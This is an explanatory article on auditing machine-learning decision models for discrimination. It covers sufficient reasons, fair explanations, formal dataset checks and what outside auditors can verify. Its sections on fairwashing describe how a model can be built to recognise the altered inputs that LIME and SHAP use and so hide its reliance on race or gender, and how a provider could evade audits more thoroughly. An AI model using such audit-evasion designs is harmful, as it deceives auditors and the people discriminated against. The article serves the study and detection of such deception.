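At first the college admits everyone with good grades and an exam pass, G ∧ E. It then waives the exam for people from modest hometowns, which changes the rule to G ∧ (E ∨ ¬R). To measure errors, suppose that everyone with good grades would graduate and nobody else would.

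| Measure | G ∧ E: rich | G ∧ E: modest | With waiver: rich | With waiver: modest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants admitted | 50% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Future graduates admitted | 83% | 60% | 83% | 100% |
| Admitted applicants who would graduate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Decisions that depend on hometown | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Under the first rule, no sufficient reason for any decision contains hometown, yet the admission rates differ by 20 points. The waiver closes that gap by making 30 decisions depend on hometown, but it also reverses the gap among future graduates. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) cites proofs that criteria from the three families can't all hold when the groups' actual outcomes differ. They differ here (60% and 50% would graduate), so someone still has to decide which kind of equality matters for admissions.

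Pooled reasons can help explain a gap in group statistics. Under the first rule, the college rejects 50 people from rich hometowns and 70 from modest ones. Bad grades are enough for 40 of the rejections in the rich group and 50 in the modest group. Failing the exam is the only reason for the other 10 and 20, so half of the gap comes from people with good grades who failed the exam. The auditor can then ask whether the exam predicts graduation well enough to justify rejecting them. If hometown constrains who can pass, the auditor must also account for that because, as Cooper and Bousdira show, constraints can change which decisions count as fair.

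### Fair outcomes and fair procedures

Popoola and Sheppard argue that a model can satisfy every standard fairness criterion for outcomes and still reach those outcomes unfairly. In their hypothetical example, two loan applicants differ only in their protected group. Both get the loan, but the model counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favour of the other.

Their definition of a fair explanation compares people who share the features relevant to the task. These people should get the same distribution of explanations whatever their group:

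$$P(E(X) \in \cdot \mid X_{\mathrm{rel}} = x,\ A = a) = P(E(X) \in \cdot \mid X_{\mathrm{rel}} = x,\ A = b)$$

Here E(X) is the explanation, X_rel stands for the relevant features and A is the protected group.

Sufficient reasons give a simple version of this test. Suppose a lender approves applicants when (A ∧ I) ∨ (¬A ∧ L) holds, where A means the applicant belongs to one group, I means they have a high income, and L means they have low debt. Two applicants have high incomes and low debts, but only the first belongs to the group.

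| Applicant | Decision | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|
| A=1, I=1, L=1 | approve | {A, I}, {I, L} |
| A=0, I=1, L=1 | approve | {A, L}, {I, L} |

Neither decision is biased, because {I, L} is enough for both. But the difference between the lists proves that the lender's model depends on the protected group. The applicants have the same income and debt, so any reason without a protected feature holds for both, and their lists can differ only in reasons that contain one.

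This argument works only with complete lists of reasons, because single reasons could differ just because of the search order. It also fails if the auditor matches people only on the features considered relevant, since the remaining features may then make their reasons differ.

Identical explanations may not be equally useful to every group. Popoola and Sheppard use "epistemic fairness" to mean that all groups are equally able to understand explanations and act on them. Comparing lists of features cannot measure this.

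### How a model can fool LIME and SHAP

Fairwashing means using explanations to make an unfair model look fair. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decide real cases by race or gender alone. For these models, both methods usually report a harmless feature as the most important.

LIME and SHAP both explain a model by altering inputs and observing its output. In these experiments, LIME added random noise to the values, and SHAP replaced some of them with typical values from the dataset. The altered inputs often don't resemble real people. For example, a defendant might have −0.7 previous convictions. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise altered inputs, then built a model that uses the protected feature when the detector classifies an input as real and a harmless feature otherwise. LIME and SHAP query the model mostly with altered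 inputs, so their explanations mostly describe its use of the harmless feature.

The tests used three datasets. COMPAS contains records and risk scores for 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The other two describe crime in 1,994 American communities and the credit of 1,000 German loan applicants. The table shows how often the attack moved the protected feature out of first place when the harmless rule used one feature.

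| Dataset | Protected feature | Attack on LIME | Attack on SHAP | Real cases still decided as before, SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | race | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The models built to fool LIME agreed with the original discriminatory rule on every real test case, but those built to fool SHAP sometimes disagreed with it. Among the latter, the one for the communities data disagreed on a quarter of the test cases, so some of its harmless-looking explanations may have been accurate.

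Pooling more of these explanations would not help, because most of them are wrong in the same way. But the attack does not hide unequal results. The original discriminatory rule for COMPAS labelled every African American defendant high risk and everyone else low risk, so a simple comparison of the groups would have exposed it. Changing only the race in each real record would probably have exposed it too, since most of the altered records would still look real. The attack has also prompted work on more robust explanation methods, such as *SHLIME* (2025).

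### Sufficient reasons for the same models

Exact reasons cover every input. A small version of the attack shows what they reveal. Let A be race, U a harmless feature and D a feature that is 1 when the record looks real. The model outputs A when D is 1 and U when D is 0.

| A, U, D | Output | Sufficient reasons | Top-ranked feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | {A, D}, {A, U} | A |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | {A, D} | A and D, tied |
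| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | {A, U}, {D, U} | U |

When a record looks real, every reason includes race. In the last row, U ranks first because the model applied the harmless rule, but the reason {A, U} still proves that the model depends on race.

Biradar and colleagues tested their scores on models of this kind, using 618 defendants from COMPAS and 100 applicants from the German dataset. They listed all the sufficient reasons for each prediction and ranked the features, allowing ties. The table shows how often the protected feature ranked first, averaged over ten runs. In the COMPAS tests, the harmless rule used two features.

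| Dataset and target of the attack | LIME or SHAP, whichever was attacked | Responsibility index | Formal feature attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, LIME | 0% | 91% | 83% |
| COMPAS, SHAP | 24% | 93% | 84% |
| German credit, LIME | 0% | 60% | 53% |
| German credit, SHAP | 2% | 25% | 18% |

The COMPAS results are strong and varied little between runs. Biradar and colleagues found that race ranked below first only for defendants whom the detector had mistaken for artificial inputs. The model had used the harmless rule for those defendants, so the lower ranking was correct.

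The German results are much weaker. In the single run the main text describes, gender ranked first for at least about 87% of applicants under both attacks. But across ten runs, the figures for formal feature attribution had standard deviations of 39 and 23 percentage points.

The theorem on biased decisions implies that gender ranks first or ties for first on both scores whenever changing it alone would reverse the decision. So when gender seldom came first, changing it alone would have reversed few decisions, provided the software listed every reason. The detector may have mistaken many applicants for artificial inputs or used gender itself. Counting the decisions that change when gender changes would have shown how much discrimination there was to find.

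These models were also easy to analyse. They had 11 or 12 input features, and their detectors used at most 100 shallow decision trees. The experiments took about 24 hours in total on a laptop.

A provider could make the deception harder to uncover by storing its customers' exact records, applying the discriminatory rule only to those records, and using the harmless rule for all others. If the two rules disagree about a customer, almost any change to that customer's record would change the decision. A sufficient reason would therefore have to fix nearly every feature, and race would not stand out. Such long reasons would be suspicious, but comparing the customers' actual results by group would reveal the discrimination more directly.

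### Evidence from benchmark datasets

*Towards Formal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Ignatiev, Cooper and colleagues, 2020) checks datasets as well as models. It calls a dataset biased if two records have the same unprotected features but different protected features and different labels. A program can test this quickly by grouping the records that match on all unprotected features. If a dataset without contradictory records is biased, any model that fits it perfectly must be biased too.

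They also trained boosted trees on ten overlapping parts of each dataset. For each protected feature, a solver searched for two inputs that differ only in that feature but get different predictions.

| Dataset | Records | Dataset biased? | Average time per model test | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,172 | Yes | 0.6 seconds | 3.4 seconds |
| Adult (census incomes) | 14,113 | Yes | 12 seconds | 64 seconds |
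| German credit | 1,000 | No | 87 seconds | 18 minutes |
| Ricci (firefighter promotions) | 118 | No | 0.4 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

The solver found such a pair in 108 of the 110 tests. All the models trained on the German and Ricci data depended on protected features, although nothing in those datasets forced them to.

The dataset check is a weak test of discrimination. A dataset can pass because no two people match on all their unprotected features. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that adding a unique bank account number for each person would make any dataset pass. A single matching pair with different labels can also make a dataset fail, which could easily happen by chance in a dataset as large as COMPAS. The model tests prove that a model depends on a protected feature, but they don't measure how many real people this affects.

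Sonna and Grastien used sufficient reasons to explain individual credit decisions. They reduced the German data to ten yes-or-no features, trained a single-layer neural network to separate good risks from bad ones, and encoded it for a solver. One applicant, Hawa, gets a good rating. The deletion procedure tests her ten features in turn and drops gender on the second step. The remaining reason consists of her age, her account balance, the duration of her last credit and her wish to buy a car, so her gender made no difference to her rating.

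Hawa is a single woman seeking a car loan, which the constraint in the same paper rules out. If the constraint is right, she must be made up, so her case is an example of the calculation, not an audit of a real decision. The paper works through only two applicants and does not pool their explanations. Ten yes-or-no features allow only 1,024 possible applicants, so an auditor could check whether the decision for each one depends on gender.

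No published audit from 2025 or 2026 seems to pool sufficient reasons for the decisions of a deployed system. The tests described here use models that researchers trained on public benchmark data.

*Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents Remi, a related method that pools comparisons instead of reasons. Remi changes each person's protected features, along with any other features that would change as a result, and records whether the decision changes. It then trains a decision tree to describe the cases where it does. Remi requires only the ability to query the model and an assumption about which features change together.

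In one test, a hiring program used only college rank and years of experience, but ethnicity affected which college people attended. Changing ethnicity reversed the decision for 2,250 of 30,000 simulated applicants. A set of 97 rules covered 98% of the affected applicants. One rule covered applicants with a college rank of about 15 to 17 and 12 to 15 years of experience. For example, the program would hire someone with rank 15 and 12 years of experience, but reject the same person at rank 20.

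Sufficient reasons for the hiring program would never contain ethnicity, because ethnicity is not one of its inputs. Remi found the effect because it changed college rank along with ethnicity. Its rules carry no formal guarantee, but they show an auditor where to look and can flag affected cases for human review. On neural networks, using the rules to block or change decisions reduced the number of discriminatory decisions by 40% to 70%.

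### What outside auditors can check

Computing exact reasons requires a full description of the model, which outside auditors often lack. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated decision systems, but auditors typically can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs (Ajarra and Basu, 2026, *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*). Companies have a reason to limit even this access, because someone with enough outputs can copy the model.

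| What the auditor has | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|
| Recorded decisions | Differences between groups, and dependence if suitable pairs occur |
| Recorded decisions and actual outcomes | Differences in error rates as well |
| Answers to chosen inputs | Whether changing a protected feature changes particular decisions |
| The full model | Exact reasons, and proof that no decision depends on a feature |

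Proving that a model's decisions depend on a feature such as sex takes much less access than proving that they do not. If a company's engineers find two applicants who differ only in sex and get different decisions, an outsider can confirm this with two queries. But when the model has many features, an outsider cannot rule out such a pair with any practical number of queries.

A dishonest company could also give an auditor different answers from those it gives customers. Ajarra and Basu design an audit that estimates the largest difference in average decisions between groups even if the company falsifies some answers, as long as the chance of a false answer is below one half. An auditor who receives a full model should run it on past applications and compare its answers with the recorded decisions, because the company could provide a fair model and use a different one for its customers.

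An auditor without access to the model can still look for pairs of recorded decisions that prove dependence, by applying Ignatiev and colleagues' check to the decisions instead of the dataset's labels. Such a pair is proof only if the model is deterministic, the records include every feature it uses, and the company did not change the model between the two decisions. These pairs may be rare, and finding none proves very little.

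Another option is to train a substitute model on the records and explain that. Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2020), in *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, did this for the COMPAS risk scores because they had no access to the original system. The average absolute SHAP value for race was 0.05, compared with 0.01 when they shuffled race among the defendants. Race therefore helped the substitute predict the scores, but it may have been standing in for information that the original used and the dataset lacked. Exact reasons would have the same limitation, because they would be proved only for the substitute.

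Jain and colleagues also treat a negligible SHAP value for the protected feature as equivalent to equal rates of favourable decisions. The college's first rule is a counterexample. It never uses hometown, so the usual SHAP methods for such models would give hometown a value of zero, but admission rates still differ by 20 points.

### When the provider chooses the reasons

A company that gives one true reason per decision can pick a harmless one when there are several, as the college could for Lisa. Ignatiev and colleagues describe a bank that refuses a loan to anyone who is unemployed or a woman. An unemployed woman's refusal has two sufficient reasons, {unemployed} and {woman}, so the bank can truthfully tell her that it would also have refused an unemployed man.

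Suppose the bank refuses 100 people:

| Applicants refused | Number | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed women | 60 | {unemployed}, {woman} |
| Employed women | 10 | {woman} |
| Unemployed men | 30 | {unemployed} |

Being a woman is a sufficient reason for 70 refusals, but the bank can mention sex in as few as ten without giving a false reason. Those ten are the refusals of employed women, for which every sufficient reason includes sex. More generally, a company that must give a true sufficient reason for every decision has to mention a protected feature when explaining each biased decision.

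The bank could still hide those ten cases by leaving them out of the published sample, or by giving an explanation that does not guarantee the refusal, such as "low savings". An auditor can prevent the omission by choosing the sample from a complete list of decisions. To refute the savings explanation from the records, the auditor needs to find an employed man who got a loan despite equally low savings. Unemployed men would not help, because the bank refuses them too.
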